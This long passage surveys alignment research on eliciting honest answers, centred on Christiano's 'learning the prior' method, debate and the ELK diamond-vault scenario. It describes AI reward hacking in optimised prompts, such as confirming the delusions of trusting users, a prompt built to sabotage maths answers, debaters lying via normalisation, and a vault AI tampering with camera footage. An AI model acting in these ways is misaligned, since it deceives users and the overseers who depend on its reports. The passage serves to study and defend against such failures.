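Some methods need no correct labels. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict what other participants say. The participants were four copies of a model with eight billion parameters, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a model about sixty times smaller. Training with this reward recovered most of the accuracy lost in earlier training to deceive, which is impressive with such a weak expert. However, if every copy learned to say what people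 would say, their answers would also predict one another very well.

The strongest grounds for scepticism come from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because truth was the most prominent difference between the examples. They added a remark to their maths problems saying that some character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five and a change of tense by less than two. Nearly every method also sorted statements from politicians and other public figures by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which were factually correct.

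A more encouraging result came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Canavan and colleagues trained it only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick out malicious computer commands. Given one malicious and one safe sequence, the probe ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 67 per cent of the time on one with eight billion. So honesty may generalise better in larger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Both models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, and the researchers didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model.

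Their political example comes close to Christiano's original fear, because training settled on whatever stood out most to the model, which was not the truth. The researchers noticed only because they had the correct answers. They warn that on tasks beyond human ability, where these methods would be most useful, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

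## How does learning the prior work?

Learning the prior is meant to work even if honesty doesn't generalise by itself. People, rather than a neural network, generalise from questions they can check to questions they can't, with the help of a written guide that a search has fitted to the data. Christiano developed the idea in stages, and the first stage needs no machine learning.

### From one forecaster to a written guide

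Suppose a city has records of 200 old road tunnels (D), including which ones flooded, and wants to forecast whether twelve new designs (D*) will flood. An engineer can read all 200 records, work out what they have in common, and make the twelve forecasts. The new tunnels use cheaper methods in wetter ground, so D* may differ a lot from D. The engineer uses ordinary judgement to allow for this, and the accuracy of the forecasts depends on the engineer's skill.

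Now suppose there are 50,000 new designs. The engineer still reads all of D, but makes forecasts for only 1,000 designs picked at random. A model learns to imitate those forecasts and supplies the other 49,000. Its task is easy because both sets of designs are random draws from the same pool, and the engineer already decided how the old tunnels bear on the new ones when making the forecasts.

In the third stage, D is too large to read. Christiano imagined billions of examples and a person with time for only a few pages, so he added a text, Z, which the person accepts as true while making each forecast. Z might contain simple forecasting models, background assumptions, and estimates such as how much more often a tunnel floods when its pumps sit below the water table. A search tries many texts and keeps the one that does best on D, called Z*. The person then uses Z* to forecast a sample of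 D*, and a model imitates these forecasts as before.

The person only has to answer two kinds of question: how plausible the text is before looking at any data, and how likely y is to be the answer to question x if the text is true. Neither requires knowing what is in D or thinking about more than one example at a time.

### The objective

Z* is the text that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

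where the sum runs over every question x in D and its correct answer y. Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives to Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they give to the correct answer if they assume Z is true. People's judgements supply both terms, directly or through models that have learned to predict them. A text therefore scores well if people find it believable and if it leads them to the right answers.

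*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 exposition, derives this formula from Bayes' rule. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(Z) multiplied by the probability of D given Z. If the examples are independent once Z is known, the second factor is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Z* is therefore the text that a person would consider most likely to be true if they could take in all of D.

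### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, the labellers know what dogs are but have never learned the breeds. Z is an instruction book for them. As before, every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs are on grass.

Suppose 100 photographs are each labelled "husky" or "not a husky". One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and people give it a prior probability of 0.01. Another defines a husky as any picture with white ground, and people give it 0.00001, since breed names don't usually refer to the ground. Labellers who follow either text give each correct label a probability of 0.9.

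With natural logarithms, the wolf text scores −4.6 for its prior and −10.5 for its fit to the data, for a total of −15.1. The snow text fits the data equally well but has a much lower prior, so it loses with a total of −22.0.

The objective also guards against a text that merely lists the answers. Such a list would fit the data perfectly, but if each label is like a coin toss to someone who hasn't seen the data, the list's prior is one in 2¹⁰⁰ and its score is −69.3.

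But the data can outweigh a good prior. Suppose the snow text gives each correct label a probability of 0.97, perhaps because snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like face in a blurred picture. Its score then rises to −14.6, which is the highest.

| Text | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 0.01 | 0.90 | −15.1 |
| White ground | 0.00001 | 0.90 | −22.0 |
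| White ground, with a better fit | 0.00001 | 0.97 | −14.6 |

More data of the same kind would make this worse. With 1,000 photographs, the snow text would need a fit of only 0.91 to win, because the fit is counted for every photograph and the prior only once.

More varied data would help. If the snow text gives "husky" a probability of 0.01 for a photograph on grass, adding a single labelled husky on grass lowers the snow text's score to −19.2, and the wolf text again scores higher. A better description would help too. "A wolf-like dog with a curled tail and a dark mask" might have a prior of 0.002 and a fit of 0.97, for a score of −9.3. So the snow text may score highest only because the search failed to find this description.

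Keeping some uncertainty in Z would limit the damage. In the case where snow narrowly wins, the scores imply a 64 per cent chance that the snow text is right and a 36 per cent chance that the wolf text is. If the search keeps only the winner, labellers will conclude that a husky on grass is almost certainly not a husky. If the guide gave both rules with their probabilities, they would put the chance that it is a husky at about 33 per cent, which is still wrong but would show that the label needed checking.

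Christiano intended Z to hold this kind of uncertainty. It might give a range for how fast a disease spreads. The first term of the objective would then measure how far Z departs from people's initial beliefs. Barnes also told Filan that the method should find the best distribution over hypotheses, not a single best guess. *Notes on Learning the Prior* accepts that this was the intention but says it is hard to see how the procedure as written would produce anything except a single best guess.

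Barnes raised a more serious rival than the snow rule. Z could tell people to copy the output of a big neural network. This text would fit the data extremely well, but people would again be trusting a network on questions they can't check. The human prior has to count against it heavily enough to outweigh its better fit. Suppose D has a million examples, the network gives each correct answer a probability of 0.999, and the best readable text manages 0.9. The network then leads by more than 100,000 points, and people would have to give "copy the network" a prior smaller than one in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ to prefer the readable text. So the readable text has to be nearly as accurate as the network. Barnes hoped for a way of writing Z in which any structure that could be extracted from the network and shown to people would beat the instruction to trust the network blindly.

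### The four training steps

People can't judge every candidate text against every example in D, so models have to do it for them. The appendix to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the training in four steps.

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and how plausible the answers in D are if a given text is true. Developers train one model to predict the judgements about texts and another to predict the judgements about answers.
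2. A search looks for the text with the highest total score, using the two models in place of people.
3. As the search moves to new texts, people judge a sample of those too, and developers retrain both models.
4. People receive Z* and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A third model learns to predict their answers and then answers the rest.

Few people could put a probability on a whole instruction book, so Barnes suggests asking which of two texts, or two answers, is more plausible. Developers can fit a model to these comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

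Each model's training and test examples are independent and drawn from the same distribution (IID), which is where neural networks are most dependable. The model that judges texts is trained on a sample of the texts in the search. The model that judges answers is trained on random examples in D, combined with those same texts. The third model is trained on random examples in D*, combined with Z*.

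Step 3 keeps this true during the search. If people had judged only sensible descriptions of dogs at the start, a long enough search would find some strange text that the first model wrongly rates as plausible, which would be a new instance of reward hacking. Fresh human judgements on the current texts correct such mistakes before the search can exploit them for long.

In the husky example, a labeller uses the guide to generalise from snow to grass. When shown a fluffy, wolf-like dog on a lawn, the labeller answers "husky". The third model learns from that answer, so no network has to infer whether the snow mattered.

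A commenter asked Christiano whether this only moves the problem to the model that imitates people, which has a strange built-in prior of its own. He replied that developers can draw as many samples from D* as they want, and that neural networks work fine when the samples they are trained on and used on come from the same distribution. Another commenter pointed out that two networks with different designs would still disagree on some inputs after identical training, so their answers don't come entirely from people. That is true, but the disagreements should be fewer when there are more human answers to learn from. Barnes adds that the models must be capable enough to learn people's judgements, or the result will be a mixture of what people think and what is easy for the network to learn.

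### Why Z is not an explanation added afterwards

A simpler plan would be to train one model to make forecasts and explain them, rewarding accurate forecasts and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. But this plan doesn't require the explanation to give the model's actual basis for the forecast. The model could identify huskies by the snow in the photos and write a plausible explanation about their fur. People would approve of the explanation, but it wouldn't help them predict how the model will label a husky on grass.

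In learning the prior, people make the forecast from Z and their general knowledge. If Z describes fur, they label photographs by fur, and Z's score depends on how accurate those labels are. They then use the same Z to label new photographs.

The imitating model's training rewards it for matching the person, whether or not the person is right. This should discourage it from learning about huskies from D and using that knowledge while appearing only to read Z, and Christiano gave the same answer to a similar worry. If a candidate text describes huskies as short-haired, a labeller who believes it will mislabel the photographs, and a good imitator has to make the same mistakes. Facts about D stored in the imitator don't help it do this. They can improve the score only if they are in Z, where people can read them.

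### Rare failures

Kokotajlo's objection about rare catastrophic answers still applies, and checking more answers reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If people check 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no catastrophe, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a million answers, that could still mean nearly 300 catastrophes.

A commenter asked Christiano whether an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. He said it would, because the network would still be learning to imitate human labels, as existing classifiers do. He also expected conditions to change between training and use, as they do for any AI system.

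Christiano hoped to deal with rare failures through some form of adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model behave badly and train it on them. He told Kokotajlo that this requires people who can tell good behaviour from bad. With Z*, people can grade any answer in D*, including those the search finds.

That reply seems fair, but it makes the rest of the safety problem depend on adversarial training. A search for bad answers can miss a model that fails only in circumstances nobody thought to try.

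### Searching over texts

A competitive version of the method also needs an efficient search for Z*. When developers train a network, they can calculate a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each of the network's numbers would affect the score, and then adjust all the numbers at once to improve it. Text has no obvious equivalent, because you can't get from "fluffy" to "wolf-like" by tiny changes.

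Christiano and Barnes proposed letting people guide the search. People would write candidate texts, or edit one to make it more plausible or a better fit, and a model would learn to imitate them. The search would then cover only the kinds of change a person might make. Christiano hoped this would be no harder than searching over neural networks, and thought it quite plausible. He also noted that the model that predicts people's answers needs to be accurate only for texts close to the current Z, which makes prediction easier.

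Language models can now do much of this rewriting themselves. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) treats a text prompt as the thing to be learned. One language model makes predictions by following the text. A second model receives ten examples at a time, with the predictions and the correct answers, and rewrites the text. In most of the experiments, both models were copies of Llama-3 70B and the training set had 100 examples. When the text described a rule too simple to fit a curve, the second model changed it to describe a more complex rule.

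Users can also state in ordinary words what they already know, for example that two quantities are roughly proportional. This is a much weaker use of human knowledge than a prior. The added sentence stays fixed throughout training, and nobody scores the text the model writes after it.

### Skill that doesn't fit into words

A search can find only what the text can express. Barnes thinks that explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples. Labellers who look for features they can name may also do worse than people who have learned to recognise a husky without knowing how they do it. Christiano similarly said that a forecaster who takes Z on faith won't be as good as one who has practised on D for years.

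Diagrams would help with dogs, but less with protein folding, where people have no natural ability to build on. Writing down everything that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, has learned would take an enormous text, and Barnes expected that people would have no idea what it meant. Christiano proposed using amplification or debate when Z is too large for one person to read, but neither method puts a skill into words.

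Barnes suggests making Z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. The search would adjust the network and the notes together. People would judge whether the combination is plausible and use it to answer the questions in D. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs. A guide made only of text would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels. With an annotated network, the person could learn that the detectors for pointy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are all active, without needing to know how each detector works.

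The notes have to be accurate, and both terms of the objective help with that. If a note describes a boat detector as an ear detector, people who trust it will label dogs badly and the score will fall. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" is harder to catch, because it works on all the photographs in D. People might still reject it if they saw that it takes no input from ears, tail or fur.

This makes the proposal resemble Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without using the network to make decisions. Learning the prior would search directly for a version of the knowledge that people can understand. Both approaches depend on such a version existing, and nobody has shown that notes on a large network can give people access to everything it has learned. Barnes told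 Filan that nothing they had in mind seemed likely to work yet, though the direction seemed right.

### Prompt optimisation

The closest large experiments come from prompt optimisation, in which developers improve a language model by rewriting its instructions and leaving its weights unchanged. The results are evidence about whether a search over readable text can compete with ordinary training, although the researchers didn't set out to test learning the prior and their methods don't include a learned human prior.

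*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short prompt and tries it on a small batch of tasks. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages from a program, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the batch, it joins a pool of candidates. The method picks the next prompt to improve from those in the pool that do best on at least one example.

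They compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the small open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
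| Protecting private information (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks, all except competition mathematics, which may depend more on skill than on knowing what to do. The gains also depended on the search method. On four of the tasks, always improving the best prompt so far raised the average score by 6 points, while drawing on a varied pool of prompts, as GEPA does, raised it by 12.

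Another result is closer to what learning the prior needs. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from a different company. Its average score rose from 53 to 62, a larger gain than three rival methods achieved by optimising prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This shows that the prompts contained some of what the search had learned in a form that another model could use, though learning the prior would need text that a person could use.

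Another of their experiments shows why the difference between readers matters. They ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mixed the usual instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of replacing it with an answer. A person would find the prompt odd but would hardly expect that effect. So even if Z is readable, the predictions must come from people, or from a model that imitates them closely, because a language model may respond to something in the text that people don't notice.

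### Reading and editing what a model has learned

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to test whether bad strategies would also appear in readable form. They built three settings with flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, the model earned more reward for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptical users. In the third, the model built a chain of words and criticised its own work, and a grader who read the criticism marked the chain down for any faults the criticism mentioned.

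The optimised prompts usually described the trick openly. In the second setting, one prompt told the model to check its record of past conversations, then debunk the suspicion if the user tended to consult doctors or check facts, and confirm it if the user followed advice without question. Models that had learned similar behaviour through reinforcement learning only sometimes stated in their written reasoning that they didn't believe the delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating the two kinds of user differently.

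Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. This generally reduced the cheating and improved performance on what the researchers wanted, because the useful instructions remained. Developers can't edit a network's weights nearly as selectively.

But in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The gap may be due partly to strategies that are hard to put into words, as Barnes feared, and partly to a search that could be better. GEPA closed some of the gap when it was given examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, even without that model's reasoning. This is a small step towards extracting the structure a network has learned and writing it down.

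The experiments also showed two ways a prompt can fail to describe the model's strategy. If the model already cheats before the search begins, the prompt doesn't have to mention cheating. This happened in an early version of the word-chain setting, where the model often left out the criticism without being encouraged to. Sometimes the editing removed the main description of the trick but left a phrase that had a similar effect. For example, an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model confirm users' delusions.

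A human prior would change which texts this kind of search favors. In GEPA, disguising a bad strategy doesn't raise a prompt's score, because stating it openly carries no penalty. Learning the prior scores each text on how plausible people find it, so innocent wording can raise a bad rule's score. But the rule must still work on human readers, so a phrase that makes a language model cheat will not raise the score unless it also changes what people predict.

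### A prior learned from people

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) learned a prior from human judgements, though on problems small enough for anyone to solve. In one of them, people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, that follow a hidden rule, and rate how likely other numbers are to follow it. A language model proposes up to 100 rules in English. Ellis's program weights each rule by its prior and by how well it explains the examples, then combines the rules' predictions.

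Ellis learned the prior by adjusting it until the program's predictions matched people's ratings, so nobody had to say how plausible a rule was. This is an attractive alternative to Barnes's comparisons, because people may be better at using a rule than at judging how plausible it is.

A harder set of problems used shapes of different sizes and colours, with data from 1,596 people on 112 concepts. With the learned prior, the program explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's answers and came within 3 percentage points of their accuracy. It also predicted that people would quickly learn two concepts that were not in its training data, and 16 new participants did. A prior taken directly from a language model did much worse on the shapes, because it depended more on a rule's wording than on its meaning.

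When Ellis tuned the prior for accuracy instead, the program did slightly better than people but matched their judgements less well. A competitive version of learning the prior may face the same choice between accuracy and matching human judgement on a larger scale. Ellis's problems also don't test the hard part of the proposal, since each has at most a few dozen examples and people can learn the rule unaided.

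Other researchers try to change the network's own prior and then let the network generalise. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models could then go through the same behaviour training and end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This is much easier than searching for Z, but people can see only the documents, and have to test the model to find out what it learned from them.

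## Does learning the prior still need debate or amplification?

When Z is a few pages long, learning the prior needs neither debate nor amplification, because one person can read Z, judge it and apply it. But the forecasts are then limited to what people can work out from those few pages, while a neural network trained on billions of examples may learn far more. To compete with the network, the full version of Christiano's proposal makes Z too large for anyone to read, and uses debate or amplification to train models that judge how plausible Z is and what it implies for each case.

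### Arguing from a library

Suppose Z fills a million pages on soils, pumps, building methods and past floods. Two models debate how likely a new tunnel is to flood within ten years, assuming everything in Z is true. Alice says 30 per cent. She quotes one page where the usual risk in wet ground is 10 per cent, and another where pumps below the water table triple it. Bob says 10 per cent. He quotes a passage that limits the tripling to tunnels without backup power, and this tunnel's design includes two generators. Unless Alice can find a passage that raises the risk again, the judge sides with Bob after reading three short quotations.

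This debate is only about what Z implies, so the judge doesn't ask whether backup power really helps. Developers hold the same kind of debate about old tunnels, whose history they know, and Z loses points if it implies a low risk for tunnels that flooded. But, as with a short Z, training doesn't reward the models for predicting the floods, so it doesn't encourage them to memorise the records.

A separate debate settles how plausible Z is. The judge has to ignore the flood records and ask whether a threefold effect of pump depth is believable. One debater might call the figure far too high, and the other might reply that a pump under water stops working. With amplification, H would ask copies of X to look up the relevant parts of the library, and would then combine their replies.

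### A library that exists only on request

Christiano imagined that Z might be trillions of words long. Reading one trillion words at 250 a minute, without stopping, would take about 7,600 years. Nobody could write out such a text either, so he proposed training a model, M, to produce any part of it on request. In the simplest design, M receives a number i and returns the ith word.

He doubted that a plain sequence of words would work, because it would probably make M's task too hard. He preferred a tree of descriptions, in which each entry explains a complicated subject in terms of slightly simpler ones, down to passages that a person can read directly. If every entry leads to ten simpler ones, twelve steps can reach any of a trillion (10¹²) passages, and M only has to take one step at a time.

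The search for Z* has to compare many possible libraries, and it would be too expensive to give the forecasting model a whole new M for each one. Christiano's solution was to identify each library by a short list of numbers, z, which M can expand into text. Training then has three parts:

1. Iterated amplification trains M to propose the kinds of library that an amplified person would think worth trying.
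2. Debate or amplification trains one model to estimate Prior(z), the plausibility of the library, and another to estimate P(y | x, z), the probability of an answer if the library is true.
3. A search finds the z* that does best on the same objective as before, with z in place of Z.

Nobody can read z* itself, but people can ask M for any passage in the library it represents.

A commenter worried that this would bring back the problem that learning the prior was meant to avoid. The debaters are neural networks, so if they learn to argue about D and then argue about D*, developers are again relying on a network to generalise. Christiano replied that developers should train separate models for D and D*, or one model on both.

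That leaves passages of Z that matter only for D*, and perhaps nobody would look at these during training. Christiano argued that a debater assessing the prior has a reason to find them, because a passage that explains nothing in D makes Z needlessly complicated. This works only if the debater can find such a passage among a trillion others.

### What each method gives the other

Barnes gave Filan an example of what debate gains from Z, in which two debaters disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One knows from experience that conservation of energy tends to work better on such problems, and the other claims the same for adding up forces. Neither has a logical argument. They could debate which method did better on the first half of the training examples and which on the second, then split those halves again, but they would have to do this every time someone appealed to experience.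 Learning the prior goes through the data once and records the lesson in Z, where any later debate can quote it. A debate can then end either in a logical step that the judge can check or in a statement from Z.

Barnes thought it plausible that the combination covers every way of knowing things, but wasn't confident about it.

In return, debate and amplification make a large Z usable. Learning the prior doesn't strictly need either of them. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* notes that the method needs an aligned model with enough time and ability to read Z and show people the relevant parts. But debate and amplification were supposed to solve the problem of training a model that people can trust with a task they can't check, so if they fail, a large Z is of little use.

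Learning the prior therefore has the same weaknesses as debate and amplification. A debater could give an obfuscated argument about what a million pages imply, and a judge's fixed false beliefs could affect verdicts on both how plausible the pages are and what they imply. Debate and amplification also have to meet a higher standard, because they must produce the right prior as well as the right answers. Christiano considered the standard only slightly higher, since answering hard questions correctly already involves judging what is plausible.

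I think the difference could be larger than that, because a wrong verdict about Z's plausibility can affect every forecast people make with Z, while a wrong verdict in an ordinary debate gives one bad answer.

### The probability of a million claims

The hardest objection is about how to assign the prior. A reader of Barnes's post pointed out that Z will contain many claims about the world, and had no idea how to assign a probability to all of them together, even in theory. Their probabilities can't simply be worked out one at a time, because the claims may affect one another in complicated ways. The reader added that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science.

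The probability of Z depends heavily on how its claims are connected. Suppose Z makes 1,000 claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, if they are independent, but 99 per cent if they all restate one fact. The two cases differ by about 10 points on the objective's logarithmic scale. In the first husky example, the wolf text scored only 7 points higher than the snow text, so a mistake about how the claims are connected could easily change which text scores higher. If any claim is certainly false, the probability of the whole text is zero.

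Barnes replied that an amplified person could help and that people would again only have to compare versions of Z, but wasn't sure how serious the remaining difficulty was. On the quality of human priors, Barnes answered that nobody has a better source than an amplified person's best judgement. Science mostly adds data, and people still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data.

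Comparing versions does remove part of the problem. Suppose Z contains the sentence s, Z′ has s′ in its place, and the rest of the text, R, is the same in both. Then

Prior(Z) / Prior(Z′) = P(s | R) / P(s′ | R)

The probability of R cancels out, so nobody has to say how likely the whole library is. But people still have to know how likely each sentence is given everything else in the library. A claim that pumps rarely fail may be very plausible on its own but almost impossible given a table of pump failures 400,000 pages away.

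### Huskies and tomatoes

*Learning the smooth prior* studies this problem. Irving wrote the notes in January 2021, and Hubinger posted them in April 2022 with comments by Rohin Shah. Irving's example begins with sentences that say nearly the same thing, such as that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and that a husky is a big, fluffy dog that is very similar to a wolf. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is still about 90 per cent. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 90 per cent, lowers the chance that all of them are true to about 81 per cent.

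It is hard to sort the claims into groups, count each group once, and multiply, because the groups may have no natural boundaries. A neural network can represent sentences as points in a continuous space, where one can move between any two points in small steps. A path from a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes might pass through a long series of sentences, each closely related to the next, even though the first and last are unrelated.

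The 2022 notes on learning the prior point out that Samuel Bowman and colleagues had already built a language model that produced such paths, though less neatly. On one path, a sentence meaning "I can't do it" came right before one meaning "I can do it". If Z included both as certain claims, its probability would be zero.

Shah suggested handling the prior with an ordinary debate between Alice and Bob. Alice says the probability of Z is 10⁻³⁰: 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. Bob accepts the first figure but says the second should be 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They split the second half again and keep splitting the part they disagree about until it is a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". Alice might then say this sentence is 99 per cent likely and nothing else in Z changes that.

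Irving replied that if the judge looks at only one or two sentences at the end, the method tacitly assumes that the probability of the whole text depends on the probabilities of single sentences and pairs. Shah agreed that a person couldn't immediately judge a sentence in light of everything else in Z, but thought the debaters could quote from the rest of Z, as they would from any long document. Irving objected that even if debate works for one kind of question, it may not work for another. Neither could say what the debate transcripts would look like.

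### When small groups of claims are not enough

Irving hoped for a more general assumption, that one can calculate the probability of Z from the probabilities of all groups of n claims in Z, for some manageable n. People seem to do something similar when they judge a book by considering a few of its claims at a time.

The 2022 notes use a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true for pairs. In a slightly stricter version of their example, the claims are that a roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each has a probability of one half. Any two are both true only if the roll is 1, which has a probability of one quarter. The third is then true as well, so the probability that all three are true is also one quarter.

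If the third claim is instead "2 or 3", each claim still has a probability of one half and each pair a probability of one quarter, but no roll makes all three true. A judge who looks only at single claims and pairs can't tell this impossible set from the possible one, so a dishonest debater could use the probabilities for pairs to defend a Z that contradicts itself.

Shah expected that a sufficiently intelligent debater would eventually find such gaps, and suggested increasing n as models improve. Irving was more hopeful that a margin of safety could cover them. For example, computers round off numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians have proved a limit on how much error this can cause, so no debater, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. Irving acknowledged that someone would first have to understand how the assumption about groups of claims fails, and said that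 learning the prior might not work at all.

### Inconsistencies between debates

Irving began the notes suspecting that the best version of learning the prior might be debate with cross-examination. By the end he didn't quite believe this, because he had found something learning the prior would add.

If exactly one of 1,000 competing explanations of a pattern in the flood records is right, their probabilities have to add up to 1. A dishonest model could give a probability of 0.1 to whichever explanation someone asks about. In a debate that covers five of them, the probabilities add up to 0.5, which looks plausible. Over all 1,000 they would add up to 100, but no single debate is long enough to show this. Irving calls this lying via normalisation. A working version of learning the prior would have to estimate the total. It could sample 50 explanations at random, find that their probabilities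 average 0.1 instead of 0.001, and lower them.

Irving's other example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it doesn't. A model could recommend stimulus to one person and higher minimum wages to another. Cross-examination would reveal the contradiction if both subjects came up in the same debate, but nobody would notice it in separate debates. Learning the prior should lead to one consistent view of how supply responds.

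Hubinger suggested getting some of this benefit within debate. A debater could point out that its opponent would have given an inconsistent answer to some other question, and prove it by questioning a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the current question. This would catch the contradiction about supply, but not an inconsistency spread over so many answers that nobody can summarise it for a judge. Irving encountered the same difficulty in estimating the prior.

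### Building Z from the network

Irving thought Z would probably be the weights of a neural network that produces statements only when asked. Barnes's proposal to add written notes to a network goes in this direction. Developers could start with a network trained on D. It would already contain useful features, so finding Z this way should be easier than finding an enormous text that contains the same knowledge.

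Microscope AI, the related plan to learn from a network without deploying it, offers two protections. Nothing resembling an agent is ever deployed, and people can inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. Learning the prior does eventually deploy a model, but one that imitates people using the annotated network. Barnes mentions that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what parts of vision networks respond to, learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds. This example of people learning from a network is encouraging, though it comes from a subject where human vision already works well.

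Christiano's view moved the same way. In July 2020 he knew of no obstacle that seemed likely to rule out debate and amplification, and he imagined Z as much larger than a neural network, with a second model producing it on request. About a year later he told a commenter that he had generally moved away from this picture, partly because of obfuscated arguments. The weights of an ordinary network already summarise what it learned from D, and a safe method only has to match that network, so he expected Z to be about the size of the weights and to reflect the network's structure. He also said this seemed really hard and might only be a new description of the original problem.

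This changed what he wanted to work on first. He set aside the limits on people's time and asked whether someone who could study all of Z in detail would be able to use it. If so, he would look for a way to help people with less time, which he expected to be straightforward. Debate and amplification would still help at that later stage, but not if even someone with unlimited time couldn't make sense of Z.

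### The diamond in the vault

That question became central to the work of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and another part chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions would let a thief take the diamond but make the camera show a diamond anyway. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't predict the false picture.

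Developers could train a reporter, an added part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want a direct translator, which puts what the predictor knows into human terms, but they might get a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach by watching the video. This is the same choice as between honesty and the instrumental policy, and again the cases people can check don't determine which one training produces.

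Christiano and colleagues look for solutions through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it fails. Any consistent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats the method. To keep the cases simple, they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables depend on which.

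They assume that debate and amplification both work as well as anyone could hope. AI assistants would then honestly help people do science, in the broad sense of improving their understanding by reading, arguing and experimenting. People who understood more could recognise subtler tampering and label it correctly, while a reporter that simulated an ordinary person would label it incorrectly.

The breaker replies that gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights that trains a network, may gain knowledge more efficiently than science does. A future version of AlphaFold might predict how a protein folds using a fraction of the computation needed by a model that can explain why. Suppose training the vault's predictor takes 100 units of computation, and explaining everything it knows would take 10,000. A competitive method can't use much more than 100. Within that limit, people and their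 assistants might never learn of an obscure property of transistors that lets the vault's AI corrupt the camera's memory. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people would give the right answer on every training example and still miss this attack.

This objection is about cost. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) questions whether cost matters in the report's story, since the owner of a valuable diamond might gladly pay more for a safer system. The post suggests that the report emphasizes cost because it matters in the real world. I think the criticism is fair for a vault, where a hundredfold extra cost might be acceptable, but weaker for companies competing to train the largest models, where Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would probably make a method unworkable.

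The builder next proposes learning the prior. If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, a similar search could look for the change to people's own Bayes net that most improves their predictions of the video. People would adopt that change and use the updated net to label the training examples. Christiano and colleagues again assume that the search and all the other technical steps succeed.

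The breaker answers that the best Bayes net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", a mismatch of concepts called an ontology mismatch. It might describe only tiny regions of space and the forces between them. People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video without knowing which pattern in the model meant that the diamond was still there.

The human prior offers some protection because people could give a low score to a Z that leaves out familiar objects. But a large enough advantage in predicting the data would outweigh that score, as it did when Z was an instruction to copy a neural network. The annotated network has the same weakness, since people can write useful notes on it only if its parts correspond to things they have words for.

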